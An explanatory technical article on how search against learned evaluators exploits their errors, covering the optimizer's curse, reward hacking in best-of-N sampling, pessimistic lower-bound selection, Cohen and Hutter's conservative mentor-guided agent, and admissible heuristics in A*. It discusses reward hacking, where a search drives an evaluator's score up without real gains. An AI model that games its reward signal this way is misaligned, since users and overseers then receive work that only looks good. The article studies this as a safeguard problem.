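# Pessimistic value estimates as a safeguard when search relies on a learned evaluator

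## How search exploits the errors of a learned evaluator

In artificial intelligence, search means generating many candidate answers or plans and choosing among them by some measure of quality. A chess program does this with moves, and a language model can do it with solutions to a mathematics problem. Usually nobody can compute the actual quality of every candidate, so the measure comes from a learned evaluator, a model trained to score candidates. The score is an estimate of a candidate's true value, which is its quality by the standard the designers care about.

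A search that picks the option a learned evaluator scores highest tends to pick one whose score is inflated by error. One response is to use pessimistic estimates, which lie at or below the true value. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents from recorded data alone, uses such estimates. Quantilizers, an idea from AI safety research, instead pick at random from the higher-scoring options in a trusted set. Classical search uses admissible heuristics, which are guaranteed to err only towards optimism.

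### Evaluators and search methods

When a language model writes out its working to find how many positive whole numbers divide 360, it will sometimes solve the problem correctly and sometimes make a common mistake. A correct solution factors 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, adds one to each exponent, and multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 to get 24. The mistake is to multiply the exponents themselves, 3 × 2 × 1, which gives 6.

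A value function scores an unfinished solution by the chance that it will end well. Given only the line with the factorization, it should return roughly the share of continuations that reach 24. A reward model usually scores a finished answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes this score as a proxy for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. A process reward model scores individual steps, so it can give a low score to the line "3 × 2 × 1" before any final answer appears. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of tree search with language models, distinguishes the likelihood of reaching a correct solution from the immediate merit of one step, though in practice many systems treat a step score as if it were a value. "Verifier" is a looser term for anything that judges correctness, from a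 trained model to a set of unit tests.

The simplest search method, best-of-N, draws N complete solutions, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 10, the language model might write seven solutions that give the answer 24 and three that give 6. The choice among them depends only on their scores, not on how many solutions share an answer.

Beam search keeps a fixed number k of unfinished solutions. The model writes several possible next steps for each, and the search scores all the extended versions, keeps the k highest-scoring ones and permanently discards the rest. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which each partial solution gets k continuations, so every round keeps k of k² candidates. On the divisor problem with k = 2, the search keeps two of four candidate next lines.

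Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree whose nodes are partial solutions and repeats a four-part cycle:

1. Select: start from the bare problem and follow the most promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Expand: have the model write one or more new steps there.
3. Evaluate: score the new node with a value function, or play the solution out to the end and score the result.
4. Back up: pass that score back along the path, so that each node on it updates its visit count and its average, as *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes.

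The "most promising" branch is the one with the highest sum of average score and exploration bonus, typically Q + c√(ln P / n), where Q is the branch's average score, n its number of visits, P the number of visits to its parent, and c a constant. A branch with few visits gets a large bonus, so the search would return to the line "add one to each exponent" even if it scored badly on its first visit.

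Classical search usually minimizes cost, while search with a learned evaluator usually maximizes value. Flipping the sign converts one into the other, so a low cost corresponds to a high value. Overrating an option therefore means estimating its value too high or its cost too low. An optimistic cost estimate is at or below the real cost.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate. This happens even when the evaluator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero for any given option, because the selection itself causes the shortfall.

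The proof follows Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner is the option with the highest score, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is at most as high. So the gap between score and true value is at least as large for the winner as for the best option. For the best option, that gap averages zero because the scores are unbiased. For the winner, the average is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero whenever noise can change which option wins.

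The overrating is easiest to compute when all candidates are equally good and each score carries normal noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The evaluator then overrates the winner by the expected maximum of N random draws, which is about 0.85 for 3 candidates, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. This grows slowly with N, since a hundredfold increase from 10 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the classical bound √(2 ln N). Errors that candidates share reduce the overrating's effect further. If the evaluator overrates all ten solutions to the divisor problem by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change.

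Accepting only candidates that score above a threshold also favors overestimates, even when there is just one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a system that keeps a proposed change to itself only if it measures an improvement. Suppose the change actually makes the system worse by e, and the measurement has normally distributed noise with standard deviation e. When such a change passes, the measured gain exceeds the true one by about 1.53e on average.

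### When the errors do harm

Being disappointed isn't the same as having chosen badly. Smith and Winkler also looked at three options with true values spaced evenly apart, again with standard normal noise on the scores. With a spacing of 1 the best option wins 73% of the time, and the evaluator overrates the winner by 0.54. With a spacing of 2 it wins 92% of the time and the overrating drops to 0.21. (The overrating figures are from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*; a simulation error had made the originals too small.)

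Searching a larger pool can still find better options when the evaluator is noisy. If true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the noise is just as large, half of any high score is noise on average. The best-scoring of 10 candidates then has an average true value of 1.09, compared with 1.77 for the best of 100 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000. The evaluator overrates each of these winners by an average amount equal to its average true value. The winning score is therefore too high to use as a forecast, but someone who only wants a good option still has no reason to stop searching.

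Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example above, this means halving every score, which corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. The adjustment can change the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others.

Rare large errors behave differently, because a larger search is more likely to find them. Suppose 1 solution in 100 is a fluent, confident write-up that ends in the wrong answer, 6, and the evaluator scores it above everything else. Best-of-N returns such a solution if the pool contains at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. That is 9.6% at N = 10, 63% at N = 100, and above 99.99% at N = 1,000, even if the evaluator scores every other solution perfectly. A quality check on 100 random solutions would miss the problem 37% of the time.

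In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives the general rule that, as N grows, the chance that the top-scoring answer is correct converges to the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range. Average accuracy does not affect this limit. In the example, the share at the top is zero. If it were one half, best-of-N accuracy would level off at one half.

When a pool contains both kinds of error, the winner's expected true value can rise and then fall as the number of candidates, N, grows. For example, suppose the normally distributed candidates from before are joined by 1 flawed candidate in 100, which outscores everything and has a true value of zero, the same as a random pick. The winner's expected true value is 0.98 at N = 10, peaks near 1.08 at twenty-odd candidates, falls to 0.65 at N = 100, and is practically zero at N = 1,000. The winning score keeps rising throughout,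 so finding the peak requires a separate measure of true value. This is reward hacking, in which the score from an imperfect evaluator rises without a matching gain in true value. Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the hacking threshold. They proved that, under some regularity conditions, the expected true value under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (2026) reports that a larger N also favours candidates with over-optimistic scores in robot control, so the problem is not limited to text.

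This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe several mechanisms behind it, two of which matter here. In the regressional kind, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for noise, which is the optimizer's curse again. In the extremal kind, selection pushes into a region where the measure and the goal no longer correlate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts typical outputs, which avoid the extremal problem, with the atypical outputs that hard optimization produces.

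Good performance on past data offers little protection against extremal errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a straight-line model that can be made arbitrarily accurate on data from randomly assigned treatments, yet the treatment it ranks highest is at the far end of the range, where the real benefit is zero. This problem motivates capping the density ratio, which is how many times more likely a search makes an option than a trusted reference distribution does.

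The effect of an evaluator's errors on search depends on the tail of the error distribution, that is, how fast large errors become rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a score as the true goal plus an independent error. With normal errors, score and goal stay correlated among the top candidates until selection becomes very strict. With power-law errors, where extreme values are much more common, the goal can rise as selection tightens and then fall back to its level without selection. They show this with errors only 1/256 as large as the spread of the goal. For heavy tails, they suggest that even a 0.99 correlation between score and goal doesn't justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14%. In their worst case, the errors have the heaviest tail on the worst options, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection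 tightens.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a similar divide between light and heavy tails, then examined two open reward models to see which kind real evaluators have. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and text optimized to score highly gained little. This is mildly reassuring, but their good result for light tails also requires errors that are independent of true value, and they think real reward models violate that condition.

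### Overrating and underrating

A learned evaluator can also underrate a good option, causing the search to discard it, as well as overrate a bad one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that even unit tests can make both errors, failing correct programs and passing incorrect ones.

In best-of-N, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one have very different effects. Iyengar gives a formula for the success rate when the evaluator only accepts or rejects, and the final answer is drawn at random from the accepted ones. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, τ the chance that the evaluator accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. As the number of samples grows, the success rate approaches τp / (τp + f(1 − p)). For p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, more sampling can't raise it above 69%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) also argue, in *The Limits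 of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, that resampling can't raise this limit because it can't lower the false-positive rate.

If f is zero but the evaluator is harsher, accepting only 45% of correct answers, the success rate at 10 samples is 61%, compared with 86% when τ is 0.9. At 50 samples it reaches 99%, so the harsher evaluator's only drawback is that search needs more samples.

Scoring errors do more harm in tree search, because discarding a partial solution also discards all its continuations. If the line "add one to each exponent" gets a low score, beam search drops it, even if the remaining steps would have gone well. Dalal and colleagues estimate when to expect this, assuming that one of n candidates is correct, that it is better than the others by a gap Δ, and that every score has normal noise with standard deviation σ. The largest noise term among the n − 1 wrong candidates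 is about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), while the correct candidate's noise is zero on average. The largest term exceeds the gap at roughly n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), which is about 8 candidates for a gap of 2σ and 91 for a gap of 3σ. Even beyond that point, a beam of width k drops the correct line only if at least k wrong ones outscore it.

That model has only one correct candidate however large the pool grows, which its creators acknowledge is the hardest case. If a fixed proportion of steps is correct instead, a larger pool contains more of them, and Iyengar's rule implies that under this kind of noise the top scorer eventually becomes almost certain to be correct. Beam search is therefore most at risk when the right next step is rare or the evaluator occasionally makes large errors.

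Monte Carlo tree search has some protection against discarding good options, because its exploration bonus makes it revisit neglected branches. But each visit uses computation, and it helps only if the evaluator scores something further down the branch more accurately. Any safeguard that lowers the scores of doubtful options must account for this limitation, because it also makes the search more likely to discard good options that merely look unfamiliar.

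## What a pessimistic estimate is and what it guarantees

The usual way to make a pessimistic estimate is to take an ordinary one and subtract a margin for error, called the width. The result is a lower confidence bound:

L = estimate − width

A width is valid if the true value is within that distance of the estimate. An option with an estimate of 7 and a valid width of 1 has a true value between 6 and 8, so its lower bound, L, is 6. A pessimistic search picks the option with the highest L, while a greedy search ignores the widths and picks the option with the highest estimate.

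### The basic guarantee

If every width is valid, the pessimistic search loses at most twice the width at the best option. The proof has three steps:

1. The true value of the chosen option is at least its L, because its width is valid.
2. That L is at least the L of the best option, because the search chose the highest L.
3. The L of the best option is at most two widths below that option's true value. The estimate can be one width too low, and L subtracts another.

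The guarantee doesn't depend on the widths of the other options, however uncertain the estimates of the bad ones are. A greedy search, by contrast, can lose as much as the width at the best option plus the width at the option it picks, and it tends to pick options with large widths because their estimates can be the most inflated.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give this proof in a footnote and call the result folklore. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved the version for sequences of decisions. Their algorithm starts at the last decision and works backwards, subtracting a width from the estimated value of every action before choosing the best one. Its loss is at most twice the sum of the widths along the path that the best policy would take, averaged over chance events. (Conservative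 Q-learning, another method from 2020, lowers the values during training instead.)

Three options show the rule at work:

| Option | Estimate | Width | L | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| C | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The greedy search picks A and gets 3. The pessimistic search picks B, the best option, and gets 6.5. Even without knowledge of the true values, the proof guarantees that if B is the best option, the loss is at most 2.

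Now suppose A's true value is 12. That is also within 8 of its estimate, so every width is still valid and the search has the same information as before. It picks B again and loses 5.5, while the greedy search would have chosen correctly. The guarantee is now almost useless, because twice the best option's width is 16. A stronger form, which Xiao and colleagues take from *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020), helps a little. The proof works for comparison with any option, so the loss is at most the amount by which that option falls short of the best one, plus twice its width. Comparing with C gives 5.8 + 1 = 6.8. Pessimism therefore guarantees a choice about as good as any well-measured option, but that choice may be much worse than a good option that is poorly measured.

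The first step of the proof requires a valid width at the chosen option, which isn't known in advance. Jin and colleagues therefore require that, with high probability, all the widths are valid at once. Ordinary 95% intervals don't meet this condition. If 100 equally good candidates have scores with standard normal noise, and each interval extends 1.96 on either side of the score, the top scorer's true value falls outside its interval 92% of the time. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) uses the same kind of problem as its first example. If noise is the only source of error, moderately wider intervals are enough to fix this. A width of 3.48 on either side covers all 100 candidates at once with 95% probability, and 5.45 is enough for a million.

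### When pessimism is the right choice

The penalty in Jin and colleagues' algorithm is an exploration bonus with its sign flipped. Favouring uncertain options makes sense when a system can keep trying them, because a trial will expose an overrated one, but a system that has to choose from a fixed dataset never gets that correction. In their simplest illustration, the greedy search picks a worthless action only because the data contain so few trials of it that its average comes out high by luck.

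Even so, pessimism isn't the best choice for every problem. Xiao and colleagues studied the case where each option has a fixed average reward and the data consist of past trials. They proved that picking the option with the highest lower bound, the highest estimate or the highest upper bound gives the same worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no rule is near-optimal on every problem.

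The rules differ in the data they need. Pessimism does well if the data contain many trials of at least one good option, whereas optimism does well if they contain many trials of all the options worse than some good one, a much stronger requirement when there are many options. In Xiao and colleagues' simulations, each rule won on half of the two-option problems. As the number of options grew, pessimism soon became the best rule on almost all of the randomly generated problems.

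This favours pessimism when the data come from people or systems that already behave fairly well. It is a weaker argument when the aim is to find something much better than anything in the data, as in the case where A is worth 12.

### What pessimism is not

Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change which option the search picks. If we subtract 5 from each estimate in the example, A still scores highest with 5, while B scores 2 and C scores 1. Subtracting the widths can change the choice only if they differ between options. When an evaluator has the same width everywhere, its estimates are cautious, but the search still makes the same choices as a greedy one.

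Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse comes closer, because it shrinks estimates towards an average and moves unreliable scores the most. If each width in the example is two standard deviations of noise, and options are typically worth 5 with a standard deviation of 2, A's estimate shrinks from 10 to 6 and B's from 7 to about 6.9, so B wins. If options are typically worth 8 instead, A ends up at 8.4 and B at about 7.1, so A wins. Shrinkage can also raise a low score, which subtracting a width never does. A shrunken estimate is meant to be right on average and depends on a good prior, while a lower bound is meant to be too low almost every time.

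Risk aversion is a dislike of variable outcomes, even when the odds are known. Suppose a gamble pays 0 or 14 with equal probability and has been tried many thousands of times, so its average is known to be very close to 7. A pessimistic search would choose it over a certain 6.5, but a risk-averse person might not. The spread of outcomes affects the width indirectly, because noisy outcomes make an average harder to learn. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends widths based on the estimated variance, since widths that assume the largest possible spread are overly pessimistic. The effect of spread on the width disappears with enough data, but risk aversion remains.

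Choosing by a pessimistic estimate more closely matches what economists call uncertainty aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. Xiao and colleagues note that choosing by the worst case is consistent with axioms for such preferences that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989.

### Pessimism about whole world-models

Giving each option a width makes sense when someone can list the options and estimate the value of each. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the same idea to an agent that acts indefinitely in an environment it doesn't fully understand. They aim to avoid disasters that the designers never thought to describe.

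The agent has a collection of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history so far, and it updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it adds models to a set, most probable first, until the set holds more than a fraction β of the total probability. A β of 0.95 makes the agent "95% pessimistic". The agent scores each policy by its expected reward under whichever model in the set is worst for that policy, and looks for the policy with the highest score. If the true model is in the set, a policy's score is a lower bound on its true value.

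Such an agent wouldn't explore much, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and computes the value that mentor would achieve in that world. If that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when the agent's best worst-case value is zero.

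Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its chance of asking for help goes to zero. Their main safety theorem says that for any event that has never happened, within a broad computational limit, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent won't be the first to cause it, though the mentor might be.

The proof uses a second world-model that is identical to the true one until the event happens, after which it gives zero reward forever. Until then the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can lower the probability of one relative to the other. If β is high enough, the altered model stays in the agent's set. Any policy that starts by causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor, without anyone having to tell it which events are bad.

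The required β can be very close to 1. In Cohen and Hutter's bound, the chance of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the altered model's prior probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, a bound of 1% requires a β of 99.999%, and at a β of 95% the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The theorem also doesn't distinguish welcome novelties from accidents, since the first use of a better method is also an unprecedented event.

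The guarantees assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both among the models the agent considers, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. The agent's beliefs are impossible to compute in general, so the design is an ideal to approximate. In a post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen says that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and is unsure how useful such an agent would be.

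The agent can still outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. At every level of pessimism, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains over human mentors, arguing informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

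Later work addresses some of these limits. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) measures an agent by its overall probability of avoiding catastrophe while it learns. The goal is for this probability to approach the mentor's as the time horizon grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to earning high reward where some mistakes are permanent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns to a pessimistic Bayesian agent and proves that it does nearly as well as the best of several mentors while consulting them less and less often.

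### When the width is itself an estimate

All these guarantees assume that the width, or the set of plausible models, is correct. With a neural network, the width is usually another learned quantity, such as the disagreement among several evaluators. A search for the highest L will then favour options whose uncertainty is underestimated, just as a greedy search favours options whose value is overestimated.

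Suppose the system gives A a width of 2 instead of 8. A's L rises to 8, so the pessimistic search picks A and gets 3, as the greedy search did. Any width below 4 leads to the same choice. The proof still gives a bound, but with an extra term for the amount by which the chosen option's L exceeds its true value (here, 8 − 3 = 5).

Selection has this effect on real data. Conformal prediction sets the widths of its intervals from the errors a model made on earlier cases, and its usual guarantee is an average over all cases. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this guarantee can fail for cases picked because their predicted values are high. In a house-price example from *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023), intervals meant to cover 90% of true prices covered only 61.51% of the selected ones.

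*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) reports a more direct test on a simulated hopping robot. A policy could choose any action and was trained only to minimize disagreement among 4 or 10 value networks. The data contained only an expert's actions, so minimizing a perfect measure of uncertainty would have led the policy to copy the expert. Neither ensemble kept the policy to the expert's actions.

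Errors that all the evaluators share are harder still to detect, because they cause no disagreement. If every evaluator gave three extra points to confident solutions of the divisor problem that end in the wrong answer, 6, the scores would be the same as if those solutions really were three points better. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved more generally, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, that scores can't reveal a shared error without outside evidence or extra assumptions. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble doesn't avoid the problem, because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes, it protects only if at least one member doesn't overestimate.

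Adding evaluators helps less when their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging ten evaluators reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them can do better than two independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's test, four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

#### How far the replies go

One reply is to use only widths that someone has proved valid. This works when the width comes from a count of past trials, because a search can't find an option whose count is wrong. Proving a width valid for a neural network takes strong assumptions. *Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee for general nonlinear functions, but it assumes that any two candidate functions that nearly agree on the data also nearly agree everywhere else.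 This assumption rules out the case that worries people most, an evaluator that is accurate on typical answers and badly wrong on strange ones.

Another option is to correct the interval widths for the selection. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, construct intervals that keep their stated coverage for the selected cases, including the top K by score. In their house-price example, the adjusted intervals contained the true price for 91.43% of the selected homes. These methods need earlier cases with known outcomes that are comparable to the new ones, and a search that produces unfamiliar answers may have no such cases. Corrected intervals can also be too wide to use. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) notes that some existing methods give very wide or even infinite intervals when the top candidates are close.

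Outside evidence can expose a shared error, but a lot of it may be needed. Afrin and Shihab designed a certificate that limits how much a search can gain from evaluator error, using two independent measures of quality. They tried it on school mathematics problems, where one measure was an exact check of the answer. With 80 pairs of solutions, the certificate was valid but uninformative in all 855 settings. They estimate that useful precision would require about 100,000 pairs.

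Cohen and Hutter's agent has no separate width to exploit because its caution comes from its beliefs about the world, so the objection applies to those beliefs instead. If none of the world models it considers predicts that a harmful action will turn out badly, its worst-case estimate for that action is too optimistic.

An imperfect width can still help. Suppose again that 1 solution in 100 is wrong but outscores everything else, and that the width is large enough to rule out nine in ten of these. The chance that best-of-N returns one falls from 63% to about 10% at N = 100, and it doesn't return to 63% until N = 1,000, so the width allows ten times as much search before this failure becomes as likely again. A width unrelated to the actual errors does harm because it only adds noise. In the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, random widths as variable as the errors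 would cut the winner's average true value at N = 100 from 1.77 to 1.45.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy known to be safe enough and limits how many times more likely any action can be under the optimized policy than under the safe one. Calibration data determine the limit, and if no limit passes the test, the system goes back to the safe policy. This approach doesn't need a width for each option.

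## Admissible heuristics in classical search are optimistic estimates

Pessimistic estimates suit a system that has to act on a score without first checking it. In route planning and puzzle solving, by contrast, a program can follow a candidate route to its end and add up the cost before anyone sets off. The standard algorithm for such problems is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968 as part of a project to build a robot that planned its own actions. A* finds the best route even though its estimates err towards optimism.

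### How A* works

A* searches a graph. The nodes are states, such as road junctions or positions of a puzzle, and the edges are moves with known costs. For every node n that it reaches, the algorithm computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n. The heuristic, h(n), estimates the remaining cost from n to the goal, such as the straight-line distance on a map. At the goal, h is zero.

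The frontier is the list of nodes that the search has reached but not yet explored. At each step, A* takes the node with the lowest f off the frontier and expands it, which means generating its neighbours and computing their f. If it finds a shorter path to a node it has already explored, it puts that node back on the frontier. It stops only when it takes a goal off the frontier, not when it first reaches one, because a shorter path to a goal may still be unfinished.

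Suppose the start has two neighbours, X and Y. Going to X costs 1 and the rest of that route costs 9, for a total of 10. Going to Y costs 2 and the rest costs 10, for a total of 12. If h(X) = 12 and h(Y) = 10, then f(X) is 13 and f(Y) is 12. A* expands Y and puts the goal on the frontier at a cost of 12. Since 12 is less than 13, it takes the goal next and returns the worse route without expanding X.

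If h(X) is 9 or less, f(X) is at most 10, so the search has to expand X before it can accept a route that costs 12. It then finds the route that costs 10. This works even if h(Y) is far too low. With h(Y) = 0, A* first makes one unnecessary expansion, at Y, and reaches the goal at a cost of 12. It then expands X, which lowers the goal's cost to 10.

### Why optimism is safe in A*

A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, the first goal that A* expands lies at the end of a cheapest route. Let C be the cost of that route. The proof has three steps:

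1. Until the search expands a goal, the frontier always contains some node n on a cheapest route, with g(n) equal to the true cost of getting there. At first this is the start node. Whenever the search expands such a node, a later node on the same route takes its place.
2. Since h(n) is at most the true remaining cost, f(n) is at most C.
3. A goal reached by a worse route has an f equal to the full cost of that route, which is more than C. So n comes off the frontier first.

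Because a low cost means a high value, an admissible heuristic is optimistic about value. It may overrate a node but never underrates one. The search expands an overrated node early and replaces part of the estimate with the real cost of the next move. This takes extra time, but by the time a route reaches the goal, its f is its actual cost. If a heuristic underrates a node, the search may stop before expanding that node and correcting the error, and so can miss the best route.

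All this depends on the edge costs being the real costs and the goal test correctly recognizing solutions, as a proof checker does in a search for mathematical proofs.

The proof for A* is close to the one for lower confidence bounds, where valid confidence intervals ensure that the chosen option's score does not exceed its true value. A* doesn't need intervals because it only chooses a finished route, whose score is its true cost. In both cases, the loss is therefore at most the amount by which the search underrates the best option. That amount is zero for A*, since an admissible heuristic never underrates an option, while lower confidence bounds do so on purpose.

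Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A**, proved the corresponding bound for heuristics that are sometimes too high. If A* can return to explored nodes, the extra cost of its solution is at most the largest overestimate of remaining cost along an optimal route. Overestimates elsewhere don't make the solution worse. In the example, h(X) = 12 is 3 too high, and the solution costs 2 more than the optimal one.

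The protection weakens when the final cost is an estimate. In *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020) used A* to search for short programs that classify animal behaviour, such as one mouse sniffing another. To estimate the remaining cost of a half-written program, they filled the gaps with neural networks, trained the result and measured its error. A flexible network should do about as well as any code that could fill the gap, so this error should exceed the true remaining cost by at most some small ε. They showed that the search then returns a program within ε of the best one. But the cost of a finished program includes its error rate on a validation set, which only approximates its error rate on new data, so the optimizer's curse applies to that cost however good the heuristic is.

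### Stopping before the route is complete

Optimistic estimates also stop being safe if the search runs out of time and commits to the most promising unfinished route. The table adds a third neighbour, Z, which has a low optimistic estimate but a high true remaining cost. The optimistic estimates are all admissible, and the pessimistic ones are all at or above the true remaining cost.

| Node | Cost so far | Optimistic estimate of the rest | Pessimistic estimate of the rest | True cost of the rest |
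|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| Y | 2 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 40 | 30 |

A complete A* search expands Z first and finds that the route through it costs 31. It then expands X, reaches the goal at a cost of 10, and stops, having made one unnecessary expansion.

Now suppose the search has to commit to a node after expanding only the start node. If it uses optimistic totals, it chooses Z, which has the lowest estimate at 3 but a true total of 31. If it uses pessimistic totals, it chooses X, which has the lowest estimate at 12 and a true total of 10. In general, the node with the lowest optimistic total can be worse than the best node by as much as the heuristic underestimates the chosen node's true total, and the search favours nodes where that error is large. With pessimistic totals, the chosen node is worse than the best node by at most the overestimate at the best node,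 which is 2 here.

An admissible heuristic is safe only when the search computes a solution's true cost before committing to it. A program that stops at a fixed depth and chooses among partial solutions by their estimated costs is not guaranteed to find an optimal solution, even if every estimate is admissible.

### What admissibility costs

An admissible heuristic can be almost useless. If h is zero everywhere, f equals g, and A* becomes uniform-cost search, which expands nodes in order of their cost from the start. A* never expands a node whose f is above C, but it generally has to expand every node whose f is below C, and a lower heuristic puts more nodes in that group. Skipping one could mean missing the best solution, because a low-cost edge might lead from it straight to the goal. Rina Dechter and Judea Pearl used this kind of reasoning in 1985 to show that, apart from ties, comparable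 algorithms with the same guarantee can't expand fewer nodes than A*. Their result requires a consistent heuristic, meaning that no move lowers h by more than the cost of that move.

An admissible heuristic can be too weak to save A* much work. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a square on a grid toggles its light and those of its neighbours, and the aim is to turn every light off. Each press changes at most five lights, so the number of lit squares divided by five, rounded up, is an admissible heuristic. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, reports that A* with this heuristic expanded an average of 495.5 nodes on a 3 × 3 grid, which has only 512 positions.

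Weighted A*, which dates from 1970, trades some solution quality for speed by multiplying the heuristic by a constant w greater than 1, so that f = g + w × h. If h is admissible, the solution costs at most w times the optimal cost C, because the frontier node on the optimal route has an f of at most w × C. Suppose the routes through X and Y again have h(X) = 9 and h(Y) = 6, with w = 1.5. Then f(X) is 14.5 and f(Y) is 11, so the search expands Y and returns the route that costs 12, which is 1.2 times the optimum and within the limit of 1.5.

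If h is not admissible, the bound no longer holds, but the results can still be good. Sahay tested A* on a 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube with an ordinary neural network as the heuristic and a limit of 1,000 nodes, and it solved 74% of positions. A weight of 1.5 raised this to 82%, with solutions that were on average 2.1% longer than optimal.

### Training a network not to overestimate cost

Since a stronger heuristic saves so much search, researchers have tried to train networks that estimate remaining cost closely without exceeding it. For the 3 × 3 Rubik's Cube, which has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, the traditional heuristic is a pattern database, a table that lists the exact number of moves needed to solve some of the pieces, such as the eight corners, while ignoring the rest. Solving the whole cube also solves the corners, so the listed number never exceeds the number of moves needed to solve the whole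 cube. The corner table has about 88 million entries. The usual way to shrink such a table is to group its entries and keep only the lowest number in each group, which preserves admissibility but weakens the heuristic.

Futuhi and Sturtevant trained networks to do this compression instead. For each position, the network gives a probability to every possible number of moves. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, rewards only the probability on the correct number, so a guess that is one move too high is no worse than one that is too low. Their Cross-Entropy Admissibility loss replaces this with a main term of

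−log Σ (k/d)^β p(k), summed over k from 1 to d

where d is the correct number and p(k) is the network's probability for k moves. Probability on any number up to d earns credit, with more credit closer to d, and probability above d earns none. A smaller β makes low guesses less costly. A second term, with a small weight, is ordinary cross-entropy and keeps the guesses from drifting too low.

The table compares heuristics of nearly equal size for two patterns. A higher average estimate means better guidance, provided it isn't too high anywhere.

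| Pattern | Method | Average estimate | Share of entries overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | Network, new loss | 8.76 | 0.00003% |
| 8 corners | Network, standard loss | 8.76 | 0.2% |
| 8 corners | Grouped table | 6.84 | 0 |
| 7 edges | Network, new loss | 7.45 | 0.002% |
| 7 edges | Network, standard loss | 8.44 | 1.4% |
| 7 edges | Grouped table | 6.83 | 0 |

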